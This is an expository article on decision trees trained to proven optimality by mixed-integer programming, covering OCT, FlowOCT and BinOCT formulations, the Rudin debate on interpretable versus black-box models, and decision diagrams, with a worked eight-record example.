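# Globally optimal interpretable classifiers trained by mixed-integer programming: what they offer for transparency and where they fall short

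## Decision trees, black boxes and what transparency means

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as loan applicants who "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases whose classes are already known. Neural networks and large ensembles of trees are common choices when accuracy is all that matters, but they are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot trace how their parts produce a prediction. Globally optimal interpretable classifiers are small enough to print on a page, and they come with a proof that no other model of the same kind and size fits the data better. One way to get such a proof is to write the search for a model as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and run a solver on it.

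Training data are the records from which the computer derives the rule. Test data are records that the developer holds back to see how the rule does on new cases. A proof of optimality concerns only the training data. Even a good test score has limits, because developers usually split one pool of records at random into training and test data, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton's example is a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. No test on the old records would have revealed the problem, but somebody reading the model might have noticed it.

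A decision tree is a classifier that applies one test at each internal node and assigns the class given at the leaf it reaches. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. With yes-or-no tests, a tree of depth 2 has at most three splits and four leaves, while a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. Most trees use one-feature splits, such as "is age at least 40?". A diagonal split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, such as "is age minus three times the number of prior arrests at least 20?". One diagonal split can replace many one-feature splits, but the reader has to consider several quantities at once. Partly for that reason, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) left diagonal splits out of their large comparison in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*.

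A tree with enough leaves can fit every quirk of its training records and then do badly on new ones. Developers guard against this with a limit on depth, or with a size penalty, a term in the objective that charges the model for each split it uses. The quantity to minimise is then

(share of training records misclassified) + λ × (number of splits),

where the developer chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, an extra split has to remove at least one percentage point of training error to pay for itself. For an optimal tree, somebody has proved that no tree of a stated class has a better value of a stated objective such as this one.

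### How CART grows a tree

Finding the best tree of a given size is computationally hard, so for decades most people used greedy methods, which choose each split because it looks best at that moment, without proving that the resulting tree is the best one. The standard greedy method is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the training records at the root and tries every available one-feature split. It keeps the split that leaves the classes least mixed in the two resulting groups, then repeats the process on each group. It never goes back to change an earlier split. Once the tree is large, CART prunes branches that contribute too little.

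CART uses Gini impurity to measure how mixed a group is. If a share p of the records in a group is positive, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero for a pure group and one half for an even mixture. CART scores a split by the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by the number of records in each.

Van der Linden and colleagues explain why greedy methods avoid choosing splits by counting errors. If positives are the majority in a group and still make up at least half of both new groups after a split, both leaves can predict "positive" and the number of errors does not change. All such splits therefore tie. Gini impurity is strictly concave (its graph curves downwards throughout), so any split that gives the two groups different shares of positives lowers the average impurity. Greedy methods can use this decrease to compare splits, but they are then optimising something other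 than accuracy.

### Eight records that mislead the greedy method

The following data set has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and two records for each combination of A and B. The label is positive when exactly one of A and B is true. C is a decent but imperfect predictor of the label. It is true for three of the four positives and one of the four negatives.

| Record | A | B | C | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
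| 1 | true | false | true | positive |
| 2 | true | false | false | positive |
| 3 | false | true | true | positive |
| 4 | false | true | true | positive |
| 5 | true | true | true | negative |
| 6 | true | true | false | negative |
| 7 | false | false | false | negative |
| 8 | false | false | false | negative |

At the root, half the records are positive, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on A or B leaves two positives and two negatives on each side, so neither split lowers the impurity. Splitting on C produces one group with three positives and one negative and another with one positive and three negatives, which lowers the average impurity to 0.375. CART therefore splits on C first. Inside each group, the best next split is on A, with an average impurity of 0.25, against 0.33 for B. This split puts two records of the same class in one leaf and a positive and a negative in the other,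 where one of them is misclassified. The finished tree of depth 2 makes two errors in eight, as many as the split on C alone.

A tree that splits on A first, although that split looks useless, and then on B in both branches has four pure leaves and makes no errors. Splitting on B first and then on A also works, as does splitting on A first and then on B where A is true and on C where A is false. CART also reaches zero errors if allowed a depth of 3, but it uses five splits instead of three. With the size penalty, the objective is 3λ for the A-then-B tree and 0.25 + λ for the single split on C, so the three-split tree is optimal as long as λ is below 0.125.

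These records are contrived so that A and B are informative only together, which is the worst case for a method that looks one split ahead. But someone who saw only the greedy tree of depth 2 could easily conclude that no tree of that depth can capture the pattern, and use a black box instead.

### Three senses of transparency

People may mean quite different things when they call a tree transparent. Lipton distinguishes three properties, and exact training helps with some more than others.

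A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand in reasonable time. The A-then-B tree easily meets this standard, but a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path that any one case follows. A reader can trace a single prediction through a tree of depth 10 in ten steps but can't keep its thousand leaves in mind. Whether such a tree counts as simulatable therefore depends on whether the reader wants to check one decision or know the whole policy. Lipton does not call trees inherently interpretable, since a deep one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

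Decomposability means that a person can understand each part of a model on its own. For example, a tree node that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 has a plain meaning. Decomposability depends far more on the features than on the training method. If the columns are anonymous codes or the product of heavy preprocessing, a short tree is as obscure as a long one.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on a previously unseen dataset, whereas deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. Each step of CART is simple to describe, but a user could not tell from the description that its tree for the eight records makes two more errors than the best tree of the same depth. An exact method that runs to completion guarantees the value of the objective but not a unique tree,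 as the ties in the example show.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested, so that every simulatable model also has the other two properties. That seems too simple. A three-split tree over columns named V4, V17 and V20 is easy to simulate, but it isn't decomposable if nobody can say what its parts mean.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

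Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an essay published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, developers should build an interpretable model rather than use a separate method to produce post-hoc explanations of a black box's predictions.

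Rudin's central objection is that explanations of a black box are not fully faithful to it. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same function and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell which. Even close agreement would not show that the two use the same features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model included race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

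An explanation can also be correct but tell the reader almost nothing. Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that influenced a neural network, but in one example the map explaining why a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it shows a flute. Closed models also raise practical problems. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, an omission that a judge would see at once in an open model but may never learn about in a closed one. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, independently, about 73 percent of questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

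All this would matter less if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is a list of three rules from CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS, and it is not a machine-learning model, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. For learned black boxes, she relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about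 equally well, and on her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid. In that work, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, and the larger gains came from reading the models and repairing the data.

Exact optimisation matters to Rudin's argument because she does not think greedy methods test interpretable models fairly. A greedy method may use 200 conditions where five would do. When it performs badly, nobody can tell whether the search failed or the class of models was too restrictive, and the eight records can cause the same confusion. She proposes that no black box be used for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and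 makes interpretable models the default for many such decisions.

### The reply from accuracy

The most forceful reply to Rudin disputes the premise that simpler models are as accurate as black boxes, and it can grant nearly everything Rudin says about explanations. Where the black box is more accurate, choosing a simpler model harms people, such as the patient whose disease it misses. On this view, careful testing can justify using an opaque model, just as evidence that aspirin worked justified prescribing it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Lipton similarly worries that winning doctors' trust with transparent models could get in the way of improving health care.

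The analogy with drugs is weaker than it looks. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* notes that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to recognise how they fail. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports a more damaging objection, that researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. But this limits what a trial can establish about any trained model, including a three-split tree. The tree's only advantage here is that a doctor at the second hospital can see what it relies on.

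Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the accuracy gap between four families of black box and simpler models on 13 data sets, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, reached 0.900, and a predictor built purely from SHAP explanations, which credit each feature with a share of each prediction, reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin but does not settle the dispute. Their other measurements are more favorable to Rudin. The SHAP-based predictor accounted for only about 82 percent of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs, even after its terms were rescaled to fit. Additive summaries also miss interactions by construction. If a black box has learned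 the eight-record rule perfectly, plots of the average effects of A and B are both flat, while the three-split tree shows the full rule.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the black box. People already rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgements, even though these often fail to match how the experts reached them. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system and its saliency maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than the black box alone. This is a real benefit, but the experiment did not include an interpretable model for comparison. The argument also assumes that whoever supplies the explanation wants the reader to reach the right answer, which may not be true of a lender defending a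 refusal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that local explanations leave the provider enough freedom to pick a convenient one without detection.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, object to simplicity itself. In their model, a simple rule groups applicants by a few features, as the leaves of a short tree do, and gives everyone in a group its average score. Suppose a disadvantaged section of society has fewer applicants with strong features. Then for any simple rule that groups people of different merit, some more complex rule matches or beats it at every admission rate on both the quality of those admitted and the share from the disadvantaged section, and is strictly better on both at some rate. For example, if a college drops admissions essays, a gifted writer from a poorly funded school loses a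 chance to stand out. However, the proof constructs the better rule from applicants' true merit, which nobody training on finite, noisy records knows, so a more complex trained model need not be better.

Rudin's position is therefore strong where the accuracy gap is small or where the two sides have opposed interests, and weak where testing shows a large gap that persists in use. Which of these holds for optimal trees depends on how long exact training takes, how it affects accuracy, and whether people can understand small trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that methods which optimise explicitly for sparse models take significantly longer to train. Rudin herself mentions reports that a company's trees from mixed-integer programming often did no better than CART, or did worse. Because interpretability depends on human judgement, Billa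 and colleagues use tree size as a proxy for it, and only experiments with people can show whether the proxy is a good one.

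## Writing the search for a tree as a mixed-integer program

Both the constraints and the objective of a mixed-integer program must be linear: they can multiply a variable by a fixed number and add up the results, but cannot multiply two variables together. Suppose a tree has room for a single split, on feature A, B or C. The program can give each feature a variable that equals 1 if the tree splits on it and 0 if not, and the constraint

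b(A) + b(B) + b(C) = 1

ensures that the tree splits on exactly one. Without the whole-number requirement, half of A and half of B would do as well. Nobody can draw such a tree, but a computer can solve this looser program, the relaxation, much faster. Every real tree is also a solution of the relaxation, so no real tree can score higher than the relaxation's best value.

The developer has to write the constraints so that every tree of the permitted size corresponds to a solution of the program with the same score, and every solution corresponds to such a tree. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX can then search for the best tree, and whatever it proves about the program also holds for the trees.

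Much of the formulation consists of expressing "and" without multiplying variables. A tree classifies a record correctly if the record reaches a leaf that predicts its class. For a given leaf, let r be 1 when the record reaches the leaf and w be 1 when the leaf predicts the right class, with each 0 otherwise. The product r × w is 1 only when both conditions hold, but a linear program cannot include that product. It can instead use a third variable c, with the constraints c ≤ r and c ≤ w. If the objective rewards c, the solver will set it to 1 whenever r and w are both 1, and the constraints keep it at 0 otherwise.

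### OCT, the formulation of Bertsimas and Dunn

In 1984, the inventors of CART thought that searching for the best overall tree was beyond the computers of the day. Alston, Hicks and Validi (2022), in *Mixed Integer Linear Optimization Formulations for Learning Optimal Binary Classification Trees*, trace the first mixed-integer formulation to Bennett and Blue in 1996, who fixed the shape of the tree and the classes of its leaves in advance. The approach became popular after 2017, when Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published their optimal classification trees (OCT) formulation. They argued that the search had become practical, estimating that between 1991 and 2015 solver software became about 1.4 million times faster and hardware about 570,000 times faster, a combined factor of roughly 800 billion. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every data set.

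Bertsimas and Dunn begin with the largest possible tree of the chosen depth. At depth 2 it has seven nodes: node 1 at the root, nodes 2 and 3 below it, and nodes 4 to 7, the leaves, at the bottom. Each of the upper three nodes has a yes-or-no variable for every feature, at most one of which may be "yes", and a threshold that can be any number in the feature's range. Each record has a yes-or-no variable for every leaf, and exactly one must be "yes" because a record ends up in exactly one leaf. Each leaf also has a yes-or-no variable for every class it could predict.

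These variables need constraints to connect them. A record that ends up in node 4 must have gone left at node 1 and left at node 2, so its value on the chosen feature must be below the threshold both times. For records that end up elsewhere, the same condition must not apply. OCT switches the condition on and off with a large constant, conventionally written M. Let x be the record's value on the feature that the node tests, with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let v be the threshold, and let ζ be 1 if the record ends up in the leaf in question. The constraint is

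x + ε ≤ v + M(1 − ζ).

The constraint includes the small number ε because solvers cannot handle a strict "less than". Bertsimas and Dunn set ε to the smallest gap between neighbouring values of the feature, and M to 1 plus the largest such gap. Suppose x is 0.7 and v is 0.4. If ζ is 1, the constraint becomes 0.7 + ε ≤ 0.4, which is false, so the solver cannot put this record in that leaf. If ζ is 0, the right-hand side is more than 1.4 and the constraint holds for any record. Constraints of this kind are called big-M constraints.

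OCT uses the same device to count errors. Let N be the number of records in a leaf, N(k) the number of those that belong to class k, w(k) the variable that says whether the leaf predicts k, and R the number of training records. The number of errors E in the leaf satisfies

E ≥ N − N(k) − R(1 − w(k)) for every class k.

If the leaf predicts k, the last term is zero and E is at least the number of records from other classes. If the leaf does not predict k, the right-hand side is zero or less and the constraint has no effect.

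Big-M constraints are correct for real trees but can be nearly useless in the relaxation. In the earlier example, a single split on C makes two errors on the eight records. In the relaxation, a leaf can give weight ½ to "positive" and ½ to "negative". For the leaf with three positives and one negative, the constraint for the positive class then requires only E ≥ 4 − 3 − 8 × ½ = −3, and the constraint for the negative class requires only E ≥ 4 − 1 − 8 × ½ = −1. Zero errors satisfies both. The same happens in the other leaf, so the relaxation allows zero errors in total, which no tree with one split can achieve, and its bound gives the solver no useful information.

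### FlowOCT

Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos removed the big-M constraints in *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) by treating classification as flow through a network. They had posted a first version of the idea as *Learning Optimal Classification Trees* (2020). Their formulation, FlowOCT, uses the same numbered positions as OCT and adds a source s above the root and a sink t. Arrows run from the source to the root, from each upper node to its left and right child, and from every node to the sink. Each record contributes one unit of flow from the source to the sink only if the tree classifies it correctly, so the total flow into the sink is the number of correctly classified records.

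FlowOCT assumes that all features are yes-or-no. It has four groups of variables, all equal to 0 or 1:

- b(n, f) is 1 if node n splits on feature f.
- p(n) is 1 if node n is a leaf.
- w(n, k) is 1 if node n predicts class k.
- zᵢ(m→n) is 1 if the flow of record i uses the arrow from m to n.

The objective is to maximise

(1 − λ) × Σ zᵢ(n→t) − λ × Σ b(n, f),

where the first sum runs over all records and nodes and counts the correct records, and the second runs over all upper nodes and features and counts the splits. The developer picks λ between 0 and 1.

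Three constraints describe the tree. Each upper node either splits on one feature, or is a leaf, or is empty because some node above it is already a leaf:

Σ b(n, f) + p(n) + Σ p(m) = 1,

where the first sum runs over the features and the last over the nodes m on the path from the root to n. A node at the bottom has no room to split, so it is either a leaf or empty:

p(n) + Σ p(m) = 1.

A leaf predicts exactly one class, and a node that is not a leaf predicts none:

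Σ w(n, k) = p(n), summed over the classes k.

Another three constraints keep the flow honest. A record sends at most one unit:

zᵢ(s→1) ≤ 1.

Whatever flows into an upper node must flow out again, to the left, to the right or straight to the sink:

zᵢ(parent→n) = zᵢ(n→left) + zᵢ(n→right) + zᵢ(n→t).

At the bottom, the only way out is to the sink:

zᵢ(parent→n) = zᵢ(n→t).

The last three connect the flow to the tree. A record can go left at a node only if the node splits on a feature that is false for that record, and right only if the node splits on a feature that is true for it:

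zᵢ(n→left) ≤ Σ b(n, f), summed over the features that are false for record i,

zᵢ(n→right) ≤ Σ b(n, f), summed over the features that are true for record i.

And a record can leave for the sink only from a node that predicts its own class, yᵢ:

zᵢ(n→t) ≤ w(n, yᵢ).

The flow constraints tie each record to a connected path through the tree. Without them, as Alston and colleagues point out, a record can "jump" to a leaf it could never reach. The solver would then need only one positive leaf and one negative leaf anywhere in the tree to count every record as correct.

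### The eight records as a program

At depth 2, the eight records produce a small program with 142 variables and 182 constraints. There are 9 feature-choice variables (three upper nodes times three features), 7 leaf variables (one per node) and 14 class variables (seven nodes times two classes). The other 112 are flow variables, because each record needs one for each of the network's 14 arrows (one from the source, six between nodes and seven into the sink). Of the constraints, 14 describe the tree and the rest are split evenly among the records, with 21 for each.

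In the tree that splits on A first and then on B, the variables b(1, A), b(2, B) and b(3, B) equal 1. At each split, records go left if the feature is false. Nodes 4 to 7 are leaves, with nodes 4 and 7 predicting "negative" and nodes 5 and 6 predicting "positive".

Record 1 is positive, with A and C true and B false. At the root it may go right, because the root splits on A and A is true. At node 3 it may go left, because node 3 splits on B and B is false. That takes it to node 6, which predicts "positive", so its unit of flow can continue to the sink. Four of its flow variables are 1 (source to node 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to the sink) and the other ten are 0. The other seven records get through in the same way. With λ = 0.01, the tree scores

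0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 3 = 7.89.

The greedy tree splits on C at the root and on A at nodes 2 and 3. Record 5 is negative and has all three features true, so it can only go right twice, to node 7. Record 1 ends up there as well and is positive. If node 7 predicts "positive", the arrow from node 7 to the sink has no capacity for record 5. Since whatever enters a node must leave it, the arrow into node 7 must be empty too, and so must every arrow before it, back to the source. All 14 of record 5's flow variables are 0. If node 7 predicts "negative" instead, record 1 gets stuck. Records 2 and 6 have the same conflict in node 5. The greedy tree therefore scores

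0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 3 = 5.91.

A single split on C also gets six records right and scores 5.93, so the two extra splits in the greedy tree lower its score. The best possible score is 7.89, which is easy to check by hand because no tree gets more than eight records right and no tree with two splits gets more than six.

Few of the program's many variables need to be restricted to whole numbers. Once the solver has fixed the splits and classes, every arrow has a capacity of 0 or 1 for each record. As Aghaei and colleagues note, the flows can then be continuous variables, because the largest possible flow is a whole number. The leaf variables are sums of class variables, so they are also whole numbers without a separate restriction. That leaves 9 + 14 = 23 variables that must be restricted to 0 or 1, and this number does not change if more records are added.

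The continuous part of the program still grows with the data, but merging duplicate records can shrink it. In *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, Tu, Fan and Wu (2026) merge records that agree on every feature and on the label, and weight each merged record by the number of originals. They prove that this leaves the optimal trees unchanged. In the example, records 3 and 4 are identical, as are records 7 and 8, so the program needs six sets of flow variables instead of eight. A sepsis data set with roughly 110,000 records has only 140 distinct ones, so merging shrinks the flow part of the program by a factor of nearly 800. Data with many features, or with finely divided numerical ones, will contain far fewer duplicates.

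### Why the flow version gives better bounds

The eight records also show what FlowOCT gains over big-M constraints. Suppose again that the tree has to split exactly once. OCT's relaxation gave a bound of zero errors. In FlowOCT, a leaf that is half positive and half negative lets through at most half a unit from each record, so a record would have to use both leaves to send its full unit. Record 5 cannot, because all its features are true and it can only go right, whatever mixture of features the root uses. Records 7 and 8, whose features are all false, can only go left. The best value of the relaxation is six correct records, which is also what the best real tree with one split achieves. The bound is looser on some data sets, so search is still needed.

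Aghaei and colleagues prove that their relaxation is stronger than those of OCT and of BinOCT, a more compact formulation from 2019. The abstract of the published version of *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* limits this claim to yes-or-no data. A stronger relaxation lets a solver rule out more trees at once, but it usually needs more variables and constraints, which make it slower to solve. Alston and colleagues have since proposed four more formulations in the same family and report theoretical improvements on FlowOCT's relaxation.

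### What the size penalty does

Under FlowOCT's objective, an extra split is worthwhile if it adds at least λ / (1 − λ) correctly classified records. On the eight records, the three-split tree is optimal for any λ below one half, and the single split on C is optimal between one half and two thirds. Above two thirds, a single leaf is optimal, and it classifies four records correctly. A tree with two splits is never optimal, because the second split adds no correctly classified records.

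The threshold λ / (1 − λ) is a number of records, not a share of them, so the same λ can be harsh on a small data set and trivial on a large one. Aghaei and colleagues tried ten values from 0 to 0.9 on data sets with between 47 and 3,196 records, using half of each data set for the first round of training. At λ = 0.9, a split has to gain nine records, which is more than a third of the training records in the smallest data set and about half a percent in the largest. Their grid therefore contained no strong penalty for large data sets. Bertsimas and Dunn avoid the problem by dividing the number of errors by the number that a single leaf would make. A developer can also convert between the scales. With eight records, λ = 0.01 in FlowOCT equals a penalty of about 0.0013 per split against the share of records misclassified.

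For this reason, Alston and colleagues treat accuracy and size as two separate objectives instead of using a weighted sum, and compute the best tree for each number of splits. For the eight records, the best tree classifies four correctly with no splits, six with one or two, and eight with three. These results seem better to show to someone who has to approve the model, since that person can see how much accuracy each additional split adds without having to choose a λ. The method also finds trees that no λ would select. Aghaei and colleagues likewise observe that every tree that some λ selects is also optimal under some fixed limit on the number of splits, but that the converse need not hold.

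The other half of the objective is open to change as well. If only one loan in a hundred defaults, a single leaf that predicts "will repay" is 99 percent accurate, and even a mild size penalty may then make it optimal. Tu and colleagues therefore maximise measures such as the F1-score, which is twice the number of correctly predicted positives divided by the sum of actual and predicted positives. This is awkward for a linear program. Both the score and the number of predicted positives depend on the tree, and moving the denominator to the other side of the equation multiplies one by the other. Tu and colleagues write the number of predicted positives in binary, as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on, each switched on or off by a 0-or-1 variable. The product of the score F and one such digit d can be replaced exactly by a new variable g with

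g ≤ d, g ≤ F and g ≥ F + d − 1.

For 100,000 records, this takes only 18 digits. The tree part of the program stays as it was.

### BinOCT and the number of variables

OCT has an integer variable for every combination of record and leaf, so the number of these variables doubles with each level of depth and grows in proportion to the number of records. Verwer and Zhang (2019), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Using a Binary Linear Program Formulation*, aimed to stop it from growing with the data. Their formulation, BinOCT, uses integer variables only to describe the tree: which feature each node tests, which threshold it uses and which class each leaf predicts.

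The thresholds are the clever part. Instead of one variable per threshold, BinOCT identifies a threshold by the path that a binary search would take to it. Verwer and Zhang give the example of a feature with values from 0 to 8 and four candidate thresholds, which we can take to be 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Two yes-or-no variables are enough to pick one of them. The first says whether the threshold is among the lower two or the upper two, and the second says which of the remaining pair it is. If the first variable, t, is 1, the threshold is at most 4.5, so records with the values 5 and 6 cannot go left. With L(5) and L(6) standing for whether these two records go left, one constraint covers both:

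L(5) + L(6) + 2t ≤ 2.

The constraint forces L(5) and L(6) to be 0 when t is 1 and has no effect when t is 0. It is another big-M constraint, with M equal to the number of records it covers. Ten such variables per node are enough for 1,000 candidate thresholds.

BinOCT still has a variable for every record and leaf, but these can be continuous, because the constraints push them to 0 or 1 once the solver has fixed the tree. The number of whole-number variables is at most

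(number of upper nodes) × (features + log₂ of the largest number of thresholds) + (leaves × classes).

The eight records at depth 2 need 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 17 whole-number variables, since a yes-or-no feature has only one threshold and the program doesn't have to search for it. OCT needs 32 just to assign records to leaves. For a satellite-image data set with 4,435 records, half of them used for training, Verwer and Zhang's program at depth 4 had 36,309 variables, of which 741 were whole-number variables. Almost all the rest were the continuous variables for records and leaves. The program therefore still grows with the data, even if the whole-number part, which is the hardest for the solver, does not.

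A low count of whole-number variables is also less of an advantage than it was in 2019. FlowOCT needs 23 for the eight records if its flows are continuous, and it has the tighter relaxation. Aghaei and colleagues argue that the changes that gave BinOCT fewer variables than OCT also weakened its relaxation, and that as a result neither consistently beats the other.

Two details of BinOCT affect what "optimal" means. To keep the program small, Verwer and Zhang leave out any threshold between neighbouring values whose records all belong to the same class. They concede that, with several features, the best tree might need such a threshold, so a proof of optimality covers only trees that use the remaining thresholds. BinOCT also has no size penalty and always produces a full tree of the given depth. At depth 3 it would return seven splits for the eight records, although three are enough, and a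 reader would have to work out which of the seven affect the predictions. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) adds a size penalty to BinOCT, and on the small Monk1 benchmark the modified program produced the same tree as a specialised search method with the same penalty.

### Numerical features

OCT can use numeric features as they are, because each node's threshold is itself a variable. However, this requires the small constant ε, which has to be tiny if two patients' blood values differ only in the sixth decimal place. Rounding errors inside the solver can then put a record on the wrong side of a split.

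FlowOCT needs binarised data, so the developer first converts a feature such as age into one yes-or-no column per threshold ("at most 30", "at most 31" and so on). Aghaei and colleagues note that the data set grows in proportion to the number of possible values and can become unmanageably large. Verwer and Zhang count 8,006 candidate thresholds in Spambase, a data set of 4,601 emails with 57 numerical features. A FlowOCT tree of depth 4 has 15 upper nodes, so it would need about 120,000 feature-choice variables if every threshold were included. BinOCT would need roughly 1,050 whole-number variables in total.

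In practice, developers who use FlowOCT on such data have to use a shorter list of thresholds. This may make the tree easier to read, because they can choose values that mean something in the field, such as the legal age of adulthood or a clinical cut-off for high blood pressure. But the certificate of optimality then proves only that no tree built from the listed thresholds does better. If the list includes ages 30 and 40 but not 35, where the pattern changes, the solver can prove a mediocre tree optimal. Anyone who receives such a certificate should therefore ask for the list too.

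### Diagonal splits

Diagonal splits are easy to add to OCT. A one-feature split is a weighted sum in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If the weights may take any value between −1 and 1, the same constraints describe a diagonal split, with a slightly larger M. The program stays linear because the feature values that multiply the weights are fixed numbers from the data. The number of variables that assign records to leaves also stays the same. Bertsimas and Dunn found that the diagonal version, OCT-H, tends to be as easy to solve as the original. Diagonal splits are much harder for greedy methods, which can no longer simply try every option.

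On the eight records, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the single diagonal split "is A − B + 2C at least 1?" gets seven right, where the best one-feature split gets six. Two diagonal splits get all eight right: first "is A + B at least 1?" and then, for those that pass, "is A + B at least 2?". If the objective subtracts λ = 0.01 for each split, this tree scores 7.90 and the tree with three one-feature splits scores 7.89. Bertsimas and Dunn instead subtract a penalty for each feature that a split uses. The diagonal tree uses two features in each of its two splits, so it would incur four penalties and score 7.88, below the three-split tree. The choice between the two penalties depends on what one thinks a reader finds difficult, and solving the program cannot determine that.

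Basic FlowOCT allows only one-feature splits. Aghaei and colleagues point out that with yes-or-no data, a diagonal split sorts combinations of feature values into two groups, so a developer can imitate it by adding columns for such combinations. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, so this works only for a few combinations that the developer has reason to think matter.

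*Optimal Mixed Integer Linear Optimization Trained Multivariate Classification Trees* instead looks for small sets of records with left-right assignments that no diagonal split can satisfy. For example, no weighted sum of A, B and C can send the two positives, records 2 and 3, to the right and the two negatives, records 5 and 7, to the left, though any three of these four assignments are compatible. The program can then include a constraint that at most three of the four hold at the same node. The solver adds such constraints as it finds conflicts during the search, so they don't all have to be listed in advance.

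## Decision diagrams: trees whose branches can merge

Even a provably optimal tree divides the training records again at each level of splits, so each node near the bottom receives only a small share of them. If 1,000 records spread evenly through a tree, each of the eight nodes on the fourth level receives 125, and each of the 512 nodes on the tenth level receives about two. Researchers call this data fragmentation. A split that separates two records may well belong to the optimal tree for the training data, but it is poor evidence about how to classify new cases.

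Fragmentation gets worse when a tree has to repeat the same tests in several places. *Learning Decision Diagrams for Classification via Local Search* (van Dijk, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives a small example. In it, men over 60 are at high risk, and so is anyone who both smokes and is overweight. A tree that splits on sex first has to test smoking and weight twice, once for women and once for younger men, which makes six splits. In a decision diagram, different branches can lead into the same node, so women and younger men can share the tests for smoking and weight, and four splits are enough. With van Dijk's 50 records, the least-used split applies to four people in the tree and 16 in the diagram.

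### Odd and even

The saving can be much larger. Take the rule that a case is positive when an odd number of its n yes-or-no features are true. With two features, A and B, this is the rule behind the eight records. No path in a tree can stop early, because any unread feature can flip the answer. Every path therefore tests all n features, and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ − 1 splits. But all that matters about the features already read is whether an odd or even number of them were true. A diagram can merge branches that agree on this, so it needs one node for the first feature and two for each later one, or 2n − 1 in total.

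| Features | Splits in the tree | Splits in the diagram | Share of records at each bottom split, tree | Share of records at each bottom split, diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 255 | 15 | 1/128 | 1/2 |

The shares apply when all combinations of features are equally common. With two features, merging saves no splits, so a diagram for the eight records needs three splits, just as the tree does.

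Few real data sets follow an odd-or-even rule, and merging saves nothing where two branches need different follow-up questions. Still, every tree is also a diagram, so the best diagram with a given number of splits fits the training data at least as well as the best tree with that number. The best diagram is hard to find because the value of a split depends on which branches merge below it. CART scores one split at a time, so it cannot account for this. Most early methods grew a tree first and then merged nodes greedily. Oliver proposed a method in 1993 that considered splits and merges together, but according to van Dijk, later studies found that it tended to merge too early on complex problems.

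### The program of Florio and colleagues

In *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification*, Florio, Martins and colleagues (2022) published the first mixed-integer program that lets a solver choose splits and merges together. The developer first fixes a skeleton, which sets the number of layers and the maximum number of nodes in each. Florio and colleagues used four skeletons, each with room for 15 splits: 1-2-4-8, 1-2-4-4-4, 1-2-3-3-3-3 and 1-2-2-2-2-2-2-2. The first has the shape of a tree of depth 4, and the last is just large enough for the odd-or-even rule on eight features.

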